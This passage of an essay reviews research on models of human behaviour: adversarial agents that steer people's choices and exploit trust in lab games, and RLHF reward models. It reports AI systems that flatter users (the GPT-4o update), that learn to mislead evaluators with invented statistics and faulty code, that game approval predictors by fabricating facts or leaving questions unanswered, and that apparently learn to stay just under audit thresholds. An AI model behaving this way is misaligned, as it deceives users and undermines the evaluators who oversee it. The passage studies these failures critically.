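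These tactics are specific to how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q$ of the reward from each option. After a reward $r$, it moves the estimate part of the way toward $r$, $Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$, and it more often picks the option with the higher estimate. This adversary got Q-learners to pick the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network fitted to human choices to do so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for humans got simulated Q-learners to pick the target only 55.2% of the time.

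### Causing errors and winning trust

In the go/no-go task, people press the space bar when they see a common symbol, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they see a rare one, such as a blue triangle. Of the 350 symbols, 35 are rare. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols.

For this task Dezfouli and colleagues gave the adversary only the trial number and a count of the symbols it had already shown, with no information about the person it faced. The 770 people whose records trained the first network had seen the rare symbols at random times and had made more mistakes on them late in the session. So the adversary showed more of the rare symbols toward the end. It still spread them out, since people can probably stay alert through one short burst.

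The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so the least attentive people do not affect the comparison. The increase of about two errors is modest, but the adversary produced it using only average habits. The first network had learned how a person's responses change during a session, and after training, the adversary applied the same policy to everyone.

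The third task was a ten-round trust game in which people played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units and gave some amount $I$ to the trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee returned $R$. The investor ended the round with $20 - I + R$ and the trustee with $3I - R$. The first network, with its summary of three numbers, had learned from 232 people who faced random repayments. Those people generally invested more after the trustee had returned a larger share.

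Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries on this model of investors, both playing the trustee. One was rewarded for the trustee's earnings. The other was scored only at the end of the game and penalized for any gap between the two players' total earnings. In a test on 209 people, the profit-seeking adversary earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. In a test on 155 people, the fairness-seeking adversary left a significantly smaller gap between the players than either the random trustee or the profit-seeking adversary.

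The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first, returning up to 75% when early investments were low. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fairness-seeking adversary also had a reason to encourage investment, because the two players end a round with equal amounts when $R = 2I - 10$, which is impossible if the investor gives less than 5 units. So it too repaid low early investments generously, but later it repaid in proportion to what people invested.

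The profit-seeking adversary manipulated its investors, who presumably came to expect repayments that later stopped. A person who played this way would be called a swindler, but it is harder to say that the system deceived anyone. Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, and nothing in the system was built to represent beliefs. It had only learned that large repayments precede large investments.

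### Models against rules of thumb

The game with two squares comes from the Choice Engineering Competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the competition to test whether quantitative models of learning can steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Competitors could submit a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that responded to each person's choices. About $6 \times 10^{46}$ fixed schedules satisfy the rules. A designer with a model can search them by computer, but a designer with only a rule of thumb, such as the strength of first impressions, has to guess.

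Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the idea with simulated Q-learners. A simple schedule, with all the target option's rewards at the start and all the other option's at the end, led the Q-learners to pick the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule optimized for Q-learners reached 64%, and a responsive program reached 70%. When Dan and Loewenstein optimized both for a different model of learning, the figures fell to 53% and 52%, below the simple schedule's 55%.

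The organizers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein, concluded that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behavior in this task. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used CATIE, a model named after the tendencies it combines (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration). That schedule did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

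However, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that a program based on a rule of thumb beat every other entry. The 262 people who faced its two nearly identical versions picked the target 69.8% of the time. The two results are compatible if CATIE won among the fixed schedules, which the organizers judged separately. The gaps Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report imply that the best fixed schedule reached about 65%. According to *Behind RaCaS*, their own best fixed schedule, also based on rules of thumb, reached about 64%, not significantly different from the winner.

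| Method, tested on people | Responds to the person's choices | Basis | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues | Yes | Network fitted to human choices | 70% |
| Pattern program of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues | Yes | Rule of thumb | 69.8% |
| Best fixed schedule | No | Probably CATIE | About 65% |
| Pattern team's best fixed schedule | No | Rules of thumb | About 64% |

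The quantitative models' advantage therefore looks small. Most of the steering also seems possible without responding to the individual. In the table, fixed schedules achieved about three-quarters of the increase from 50% to 70%, though the comparison is rough because different teams designed the entries.

The pattern program first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth, before making rewards more frequent again. If the person tries the other square, the sequence pauses until they commit to the target again. The program places rewards on the other square when it expects the person to be following the pattern, and leaves any that remain for the final rounds.

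Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that people stay because they value regularity itself, which models based only on learning from rewards leave out. Alternatively, people may learn from a biased sample of rewards. The competition's results cannot show which explanation is right, because the program also hid the other square's rewards. For people who stayed with the target, the target did yield more reward per choice than the other square. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a taste for predictability from a sense of control, a dislike of risk or ordinary reinforcement.

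*Behind RaCaS* reports that the designers got their idea from colleagues who tested the fixed schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers reasoned about what players would believe and which guesses they would try to confirm, then wrote a program that tracks only choices and rewards. The steering therefore drew on the designers' own model of players' mental states, although the program contained no such model. The adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues found its tactics without anyone modeling mental states.

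Following the pattern cost people money. Players who faced the program earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28.

### Who is susceptible

People vary widely around averages near 70%. *Attractor Inversion*, a paper by George, Iyer and colleagues listed by the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes steering in the choice game and the go/no-go task with networks of only four units. Networks this small are easier to analyze than those of Dezfouli and colleagues. Researchers can work out the fixed point, where a modeled person's preference would settle if the same event, such as an unrewarded choice, kept happening.

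In the choice game, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 under the adversary. If these figures are log-odds of picking one of the options, they correspond to probabilities of 44% and 75%. George and colleagues conclude that an adversary changes the whole pattern of a person's responses rather than winning one choice at a time. But a fixed point describes what would happen under endless repetition, which no participant experiences, so a large shift in it need not mean an equally large change in behavior. For example, one fixed point in the go/no-go task moved from −2.81 to +1.32, but Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary caused only about two extra errors there.

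George and colleagues found that people with lower fixed points before any steering tended to be more susceptible to it, with a correlation of −0.60. They classed 36% of people as resistant, and these people had started out nearly indifferent between the options. The correlation leaves almost two-thirds of the variation in susceptibility unexplained. Part of the correlation may also be automatic, because if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, people who start lower have more room to rise.

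The same method could help catch manipulation. George and colleagues propose fitting a small network to each user's records and flagging users whose fixed points drift outside the normal range. An auditor who did this would also be using a behavior model, and could use it to identify the most susceptible users.

### Does manipulation need a model of the mind?

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. By intent they mean that the system can be understood as planning how its behavior will affect some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about theory of mind. The adversary in the choice game has an incentive to influence people because it scores only when they pick the target. It fits the description of intent because training taught it to choose rewards for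 their later effects, and it acts covertly by hiding rewards where people are unlikely to look. The harm is a few cents at most, but it could be greater if the stakes were higher. Manipulation therefore does not require a model of mental states.

The first network may represent beliefs implicitly. After a run of rewards on the left, people expect another reward there, and the network's summary has to track something related to that expectation to predict what they do next. Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, fitted a similar network, with seven units, to people guessing the next item in sequences of zeros and ones. Its internal state came to match a running tally of which pairs of outcomes had occurred recently. One could calculate an expectation from such a tally, but the tally is a record of what the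 person has seen. Like the railway's rule for Ana, the network of Dezfouli and colleagues has no input for what other people tell a player, so it would miss any change of belief caused by what they say.

If such a summary counts as a model of the mind, then almost any program that predicts a person's next action from earlier ones has one, and a proposal to keep theory of mind out of AI would have to exclude nearly all of these programs.

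A more serious objection is that the tasks are tiny. The adversary controlled every reward people saw, and little was at stake. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a standardized effect of 1.16 for their program. They also cite a meta-analysis of nudges, subtle changes in how choices are presented, which found an average effect of only 0.04 after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. Models fitted to a narrow task can also fail outside it. Godara and colleagues first fitted their network to sequences like tosses of a biased coin. They then repeatedly looked for the task on which the current network would do worst, tested people on it and refitted the network. The first such task was a sequence that almost always alternated between zero and one. People did better than the network predicted on every task chosen this way. An adversary trained on the first network would have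 been optimized for players who could not spot an alternation.

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested steering in a richer setting, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players cook and deliver soup. They trained an agent only on recordings of people playing together, then gave double points for soups that the human partner delivered. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter beside its partner, who in one game put down an onion and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had done this, but some players had put plates down by mistake and others had picked up plates that happened to be nearby, and the agent could combine the two. The study had only ten human testers, and a cooking game is still far simpler than persuading someone in conversation.

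In other kitchens, where tomato soup was worth double, Hong and colleagues added a learned code for the partner's current strategy, which the agent estimated from recent moves. The agent could then block the way to the onions while its partner was heading there and stop when the partner turned to the tomatoes. It scored higher than an agent that had the same history but no such code, so representing the partner's strategy separately made steering more effective, although the plate trick had worked without it. The code might represent an intention or only a direction of movement.

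The steering in these experiments came from the optimizer. The first network of Dezfouli and colleagues only produces probabilities, and in the trust game the same network helped train both a greedy trustee and a fair one. But the choice of model mattered a great deal. Against simulated human players, the adversary trained on human choices reached 76.4%, while the one trained on Q-learners, the wrong model of these players, reached 58.1%, less than a third as far above 50%.

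Engineers cannot always separate the two parts. The agent that passed plates had no component for predicting its partner, so its designers could not have removed the human model by deleting one. The agent learned directly from the recordings to estimate which of its own moves led to higher scores, and those estimates incorporated how people responded to a nearby plate.

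## Predicting what people will approve of

The networks Dezfouli and colleagues fitted to people's choices predicted which square someone would pick. An approval predictor similarly predicts which of several outputs people will rate highest. Developers of language models call it a reward model, and they train chatbots to score well on it in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

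### How the training works

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. To train it, developers show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores by assuming that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

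Training adjusts $r$ to minimize the sum of $-\log P$ over the raters' choices. Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One response agrees, the other corrects the mistake, and 60% of raters prefer the one that agrees. The scores fit these choices best when the agreeing response scores higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

The language model is the next thing to train. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Their raters chose among four responses at a time, which needs only a small change to the formula. They then trained the language model to maximize

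$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

where $\rho(y|x)$ is the probability that the original model gives response $y$, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability under the model in training. The second term, called the KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting far from the original. It keeps the text natural and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. The ideal solution is

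$$\pi(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the Great Wall example, where six raters in ten prefer agreement, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the original model was equally likely to agree or correct, the trained model agrees 69% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 98% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this effect for sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They prove that the change also depends on how evenly split the original model's answers were. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that originally agreed with the false claim about the Great Wall once in 10,000 times would still do so less than 1% of the time.

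This procedure doesn't require a representation of what raters believe. Raters might prefer the agreeable response because they share the user's mistake or because correcting people seems rude, two explanations that Shapira and colleagues consider. Both could produce the same choices, and a reward model can fit those choices without distinguishing between the explanations. Like the railway's rule for Ana, the reward model also wouldn't reflect a change of mind. If every rater learned the truth about the Great Wall tomorrow, it would keep scoring the agreeable response higher until someone retrained it.

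A reward model is a behavior model of human judgment. Developers usually build it from a language model, which may represent beliefs implicitly, but the training doesn't depend on its doing so. The reward model usually doesn't represent individual raters. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, pooled judgments from raters who picked the same response out of four only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

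### What approval is worth after optimization

In the transit example from *Thoughts on Human Models*, fitting the system to the inspectors' tastes makes their approval weaker evidence of quality. It also makes approval more common, which people can mistake for progress. Suppose 10 of 100 designs are good, and the inspectors approve 9 of those and 18 of the 90 bad ones. If optimizing for approval raises the number of bad designs they approve from 18 to 72 and adds no good ones, the chance that an approved design is good falls from one in three to one in nine. The share of designs they approve triples from 27% to 81%.

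Optimization can also make the designs better. If it raised the number of good designs to 50, and inspectors still passed nine in ten good designs and four in five bad ones, they would approve 45 good designs and 40 bad ones. An approved design would then be more likely to be good than at the start, even though inspectors would miss most of the bad ones. The harm from optimization depends on how much of the extra approval comes from real improvement.

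A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the one-in-nine case, an independent audit that passes nine in ten good designs and one in five bad ones would raise the chance that a design passing both checks is good to 36%. A second panel with exactly the same tastes as the first would leave the chance at one in nine.

Ziegler and colleagues used human ratings to train a model to write summaries, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters from the same pool preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers did not believe that the model was really this good. They suspected that some raters were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy. Copying did help with accuracy, and by their own count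 55 of 60 summaries were accurate. But they warned that testing a model on the raters who trained it is "perilous", because it shows only that the model has learned to satisfy them.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the audit worry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge answers that the researchers could check. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers recruited 35 people for the questions and 10 students for the programs, and paid them more for correct judgments.

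For the questions, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and the other to general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

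| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example with invented statistics, and at writing faulty, hard-to-read programs that passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the answers became more correct and misled evaluators far less often.

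However, the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models got no story, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether it was true. In a rerun, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

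Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as predicted approval rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not improve, but does not by itself explain why accuracy originally fell as predicted approval rose.

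*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that many developers have to shorten texts and that real evaluators also lack the time to check long ones. Their human results are still evidence about the models they trained, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. But a model that cannot find the right answer can raise its approval only by making wrong answers look right, as in the one-in-nine case, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

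### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

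The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI thought that this, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

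OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. In a small trial, users' ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. This was weak evidence, because the company had trained the model partly on ratings of the same kind. The standard tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were the most independent check OpenAI had, because they judged the model partly against the company's written guidelines for model behavior. OpenAI overruled them because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release.

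User ratings may be riskier than ratings from paid raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person shares any mistake in the prompt. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, according to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. Training on such data can also lead a model to single out vulnerable users.

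Chatbots remained sycophantic after OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. The study's 2025 preprint reports that the conversation also increased their trust in the model, which gives developers who rely on users' opinions an incentive to keep it sycophantic.

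### Mistaken raters and mistaken predictors

Optimizing for predicted approval can go wrong because raters approve of the wrong things, or because the predictor is wrong about what raters approve of. The audit worry is mainly about mistaken raters, and it would remain even if the predictor were perfect.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for a bias toward agreement. They took factual questions on which a user had pushed for a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them for each, and scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and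 less sycophantic on the others, so optimizing for predicted approval favored the truth on most prompts. Whether the bias on the rest came from the human raters or from the reward models can't be determined from the scores alone.

Raters are especially likely to approve of a false answer when they can't check it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated shopping assistant that had information about product features, while the user could see only prices. The researchers measured how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs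 from its answers to multiple-choice questions, and concluded that it had become less committed to telling shoppers the truth but not much more confused about the products.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, isolated the errors that come from the predictor. They used two large reward models as the standard of quality and had them label all the training data, so the simulated raters were right by definition. They fitted smaller reward models to these labels, then trained language models with one to two billion parameters to score higher on the smaller reward models. By the end, quality had leveled off rather than fallen, and 41% to 66% of the gain in predicted approval was not matched by a gain in quality.

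The language models' faults depended on which predictor they were trained against. One predictor gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained against it made up facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Another gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and models trained against it left 67% to 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Sycophancy did not increase with either predictor, perhaps because the simulated raters had marked it down.

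Better predictors reduced the problem. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 responses without further training, the share of the gain that did not reflect better quality fell from 42% with predictors fitted to 5,000 labeled pairs to 17% with predictors fitted to 80,000. A more accurate human model is therefore the remedy for this kind of error. It would not correct for raters' mistakes, because a perfect predictor would reproduce all of them.

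Correcting for raters' mistakes requires information from another source. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They proved that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy with the smallest possible change to the trained model, but they have not tested the method. Someone also has to know which beliefs are false, so the method adds an independent check to the training.

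Wang and colleagues tested audits during training. They scored a random sample of responses by the quality standard and penalized the model for approval that quality did not justify. They kept the average penalty constant, so each penalty was larger when audits were rarer. Without audits, separate AI judges preferred the trained model's response to the original model's 66.6% of the time. Auditing 2% of responses raised this only to 67.2%, while auditing 20% raised it to 71.4%. Checking only the responses on which two predictors strongly disagreed raised it to 73.1%. The model showed weak signs of learning to stay just below the level of disagreement that triggered a check.

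### A flipped sign

Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example of a dangerous bug was a misplaced minus sign. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this kind of bug. One of their tasks was to continue book passages in a positive, happy tone, and they told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A code change then reversed the sign of the reward.

This would normally have produced gibberish, because a model that maximizes $-R$ gains by drifting away from ordinary language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which put the penalty the right way round again. In effect, the model was maximizing

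$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

The ideal solution is now proportional to $\rho(y|x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$, which favors fluent text that raters like least. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

The incident supports the claim that bugs are worse in systems with information about human preferences. If the reward had been for long passages, the same bug would have produced short ones. The approval predictor instead gave the optimizer detailed information about what people find offensive. The harm was slight because the model only wrote text and anyone who read a few lines would have seen the problem. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater stop the training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. That would work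 for a bug this obvious, but it probably would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which the users in the trial liked.

### Threats

The worry about threats requires much more than a bug. The system must protect what people value, and someone must know this, be able to harm what it protects, and want something the system can provide. The system must then give in to the threat.

None of the cases above tests this, because a reward model only scores text and nobody threatened to harm anything in order to change what a model did. The users who pushed for wrong answers exploited a tendency to agree, not a concern for people's welfare. A test would need an agent that can take actions, and an outsider who threatens, say, to leak patients' records unless the agent hands over money. Researchers could then compare agents trained with and without approval data. A more accurate approval predictor might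 increase this risk, because a threat against what people value works best on a system that values the same things.

### What is lost without approval data

Ratings also carry information about what people want, and a system without that information will go wrong in other ways. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that when people write out an objective, they usually leave out things they care about.

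Ziegler and colleagues were able to measure part of this drawback. They trained one model on raters' choices and another to score well with a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Raters preferred the first model's continuations for 77% of the passages. These raters came from the same pool as those who had supplied the training data. That overlap made the comparison with human-written summaries unreliable, but it matters less here because whether a passage sounds happy depends largely on how readers perceive it.

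In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, between 34% and 59% of the gain in predicted approval was real, and a developer who stopped using the approval predictor would lose that real gain too. When they tried the cruder fix of penalizing long responses, the judges preferred the trained model's response only 60.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% without the penalty. OpenAI still considers user ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

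Developers can sometimes reward correctness directly, as Wen and colleagues did with programs that had to pass a full set of tests. No such test exists for whether a joke is cruel or a reply is tactless. The sign-flip bug reversed the effect of ratings meant to discourage the model from writing explicit text. Without those ratings, the bug could not have pushed the model toward what people find offensive, but the researchers would have needed another way to teach the model what to avoid.

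## Habit, script and belief models compared on the same tasks

The networks that Dezfouli and colleagues used to steer people had no separate representation of beliefs, and a reward model can work without one too. Mental-state models take more effort to build, and several groups have tested them against simpler models on the same tasks. There are two main ways to build a mental-state model. Researchers can write down how beliefs and desires lead to actions and then infer those beliefs and desires from what a person does, or they can train a network on behavior and see whether it learns to allow for mistaken beliefs.

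### Inverse planning

Reasoning backward in this way is called inverse planning. It starts from a planner, a rule that gives the probability of each action for someone with particular beliefs and desires. An observer then applies Bayes' theorem to find which beliefs and desires best account for what the person did. For one action $a$, belief $b$ and desire $d$, and assuming that beliefs and desires are independent beforehand,

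$$P(b, d \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, d)\, P(b)\, P(d)$$

The planner supplies $P(a \mid b, d)$, the probability of an action given the person's beliefs and desires. This is usually proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the payoff the person expects from the action. The larger $\beta$ is, the more consistently the person takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose Ana leaves her office for lunch. A café is two blocks to the left and a noodle bar is six blocks to the right. The café is open, but she may have heard otherwise. Lunch at the place she prefers is worth 10 to her and lunch at the other is worth 6. A closed café is worth nothing, and each block she walks subtracts 0.5 from that value. From her past lunches, an observer estimates a 90% chance that she prefers the café and a 10% chance that she believes it is closed today. The observer then sees her turn right,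 toward the noodle bar.

If Ana prefers the café but believes it is closed, turning right is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to her and turning left is worth −1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, she turns right with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5 \times 4})$, or 88%. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Ana prefers | She believes the café is | Probability beforehand | Probability of turning right | Probability after she turns right |
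|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Open | 81% | 5% | 20% |
| Café | Closed | 9% | 88% | 41% |
| Noodle bar | Open | 9% | 73% | 34% |
| Noodle bar | Closed | 1% | 98% | 5% |

After one turn, the probability that Ana believes the café is closed has risen from 10% to 46%. An observer who left out beliefs and assumed Ana knew the café was open could explain the turn only by her tastes or by chance. That observer would put the probability that she prefers the noodle bar at 63%, compared with 39% in the full model.

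In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) applied the method to whole walks. They added a model of what a walker can see from each point and how that changes the walker's beliefs. In their main example, a student looks for lunch on a campus with parking for two food trucks. He can see a Korean truck from his office, but he walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The Mexican truck never appears, but people who watched the animation judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find that truck behind the building. The model gave similar answers.

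In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) found that such a model matched people's judgments substantially better than two simpler variants. In one, walkers always know where the trucks are. In the other, they start with a belief and never revise it.

These experiments measure how closely the models agree with human observers. The student is a shape in an animation, so nobody can check what he believed. The same behavior can also have several explanations. In another example from the 2011 paper, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have believed it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try.

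Inverse planning is also hard to scale, because someone has to specify the planner and list the possible beliefs and desires, and the observer has to update the probability of every combination at each step. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out the calculation for a whole sequence of actions, then simplifies it by assuming that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly. The observer then has to infer only goals and states of the world, but the assumption rules out false beliefs.

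### ToMnet

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried to predict agents' behavior without a hand-written planner. Their network, ToMnet, learns from observations of many agents. One part condenses an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers that describes its character. Another turns what the agent has done so far in the current episode into a second list, intended to capture its present state of mind. A final part combines both lists with the current scene to predict what the agent will do. The agents were simple programs and neural networks moving around small grids, not people.

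The researchers gave ToMnet a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with young children. Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves, someone moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. In the grid version, an agent sees the object it prefers but has to walk to a star before returning to collect it. When the agent reaches the star, the objects sometimes swap places. If the swap happens within two squares of the agent, the agent sees it and becomes much less likely to turn back. If the swap happens farther away, the agent heads for the place where the object used to be.

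ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including swaps that the agent missed, and still predicted both patterns for agents outside its training data. It did so even when its training data contained no swaps. Its predictions were less clear-cut than the agents' behavior because it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect.

The result is ambiguous in the same way as the chimpanzee experiments. ToMnet may track what each agent believes, or it may have learned that agents respond to nearby objects and ignore changes farther away. It also learned to infer from past behavior how far different agents could see, but a distance rule with a different cutoff for each agent could explain that too.

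Rabinowitz and colleagues had to supply labels to get ToMnet to report beliefs. They trained the agents to state where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those statements from the agents' behavior. ToMnet learned to report false beliefs correctly in many cases. But it produces belief reports and action predictions as separate outputs, so changing a reported belief would not change the predicted action. The report is therefore not an explicit representation. The researchers also pointed out that such labels aren't available for real people.

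### Predicting where simulated walkers will go

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its network learns from behavior, as ToMnet does, but has labeled slots for beliefs and desires, and its predictions depend on their contents.

The researchers simulated people walking to 24 destinations of six kinds, such as places to eat, study or exercise, with four of each kind. Each walker has fixed preferences and beliefs about which places are open. Every place is open, so the only possible mistake is to believe that one is closed. For each walk, the simulator picks a kind of activity according to the walker's preferences, then a destination of that kind that the walker believes is open. The walker takes a route close to the shortest. Because the researchers wrote the simulator, they knew every walker's beliefs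 and desires exactly.

The researchers trained the models on 2,040 walks by 15 walkers, under eight patterns of belief with at most five supposed closures each. They then tested the models on two new patterns with five supposed closures each, both for the same walkers and for 15 new ones. Each model had to predict the destination from part of a route.

They compared six models:

- *Visit frequency* picks the place the walker went to most often in ten earlier walks and ignores the current one.
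- *Path only* is a neural network that sees the current walk so far.
- *Path plus history* also sees the ten earlier walks and five recent ones.
- *Path plus history, with belief and desire training* must also estimate the walker's beliefs and preferences, but it can predict the destination without using those estimates.
- *Explicit beliefs and desires* makes the same estimates, but the part that predicts the destination receives only those estimates and a summary of the current path. All information from earlier walks has to pass through them.
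- *The Bayesian reference* combines the walker's past visits with a calculation of how well each step fits a short route to each destination.

Random guessing would be right 4.2% of the time. With half the path visible and unfamiliar patterns of belief, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Familiar walkers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Visit frequency | 13.3% | 14.2% |
| Path only | 25.8% | 27.5% |
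| Path plus history | 26.3% | 28.3% |
| Path plus history, with belief and desire training | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Explicit beliefs and desires | 34.4% | 38.0% |
| Bayesian reference | 34.0% | 39.8% |

Visit frequency is a statistic about one person's habits, so it is not a population model, and the study did not include one.

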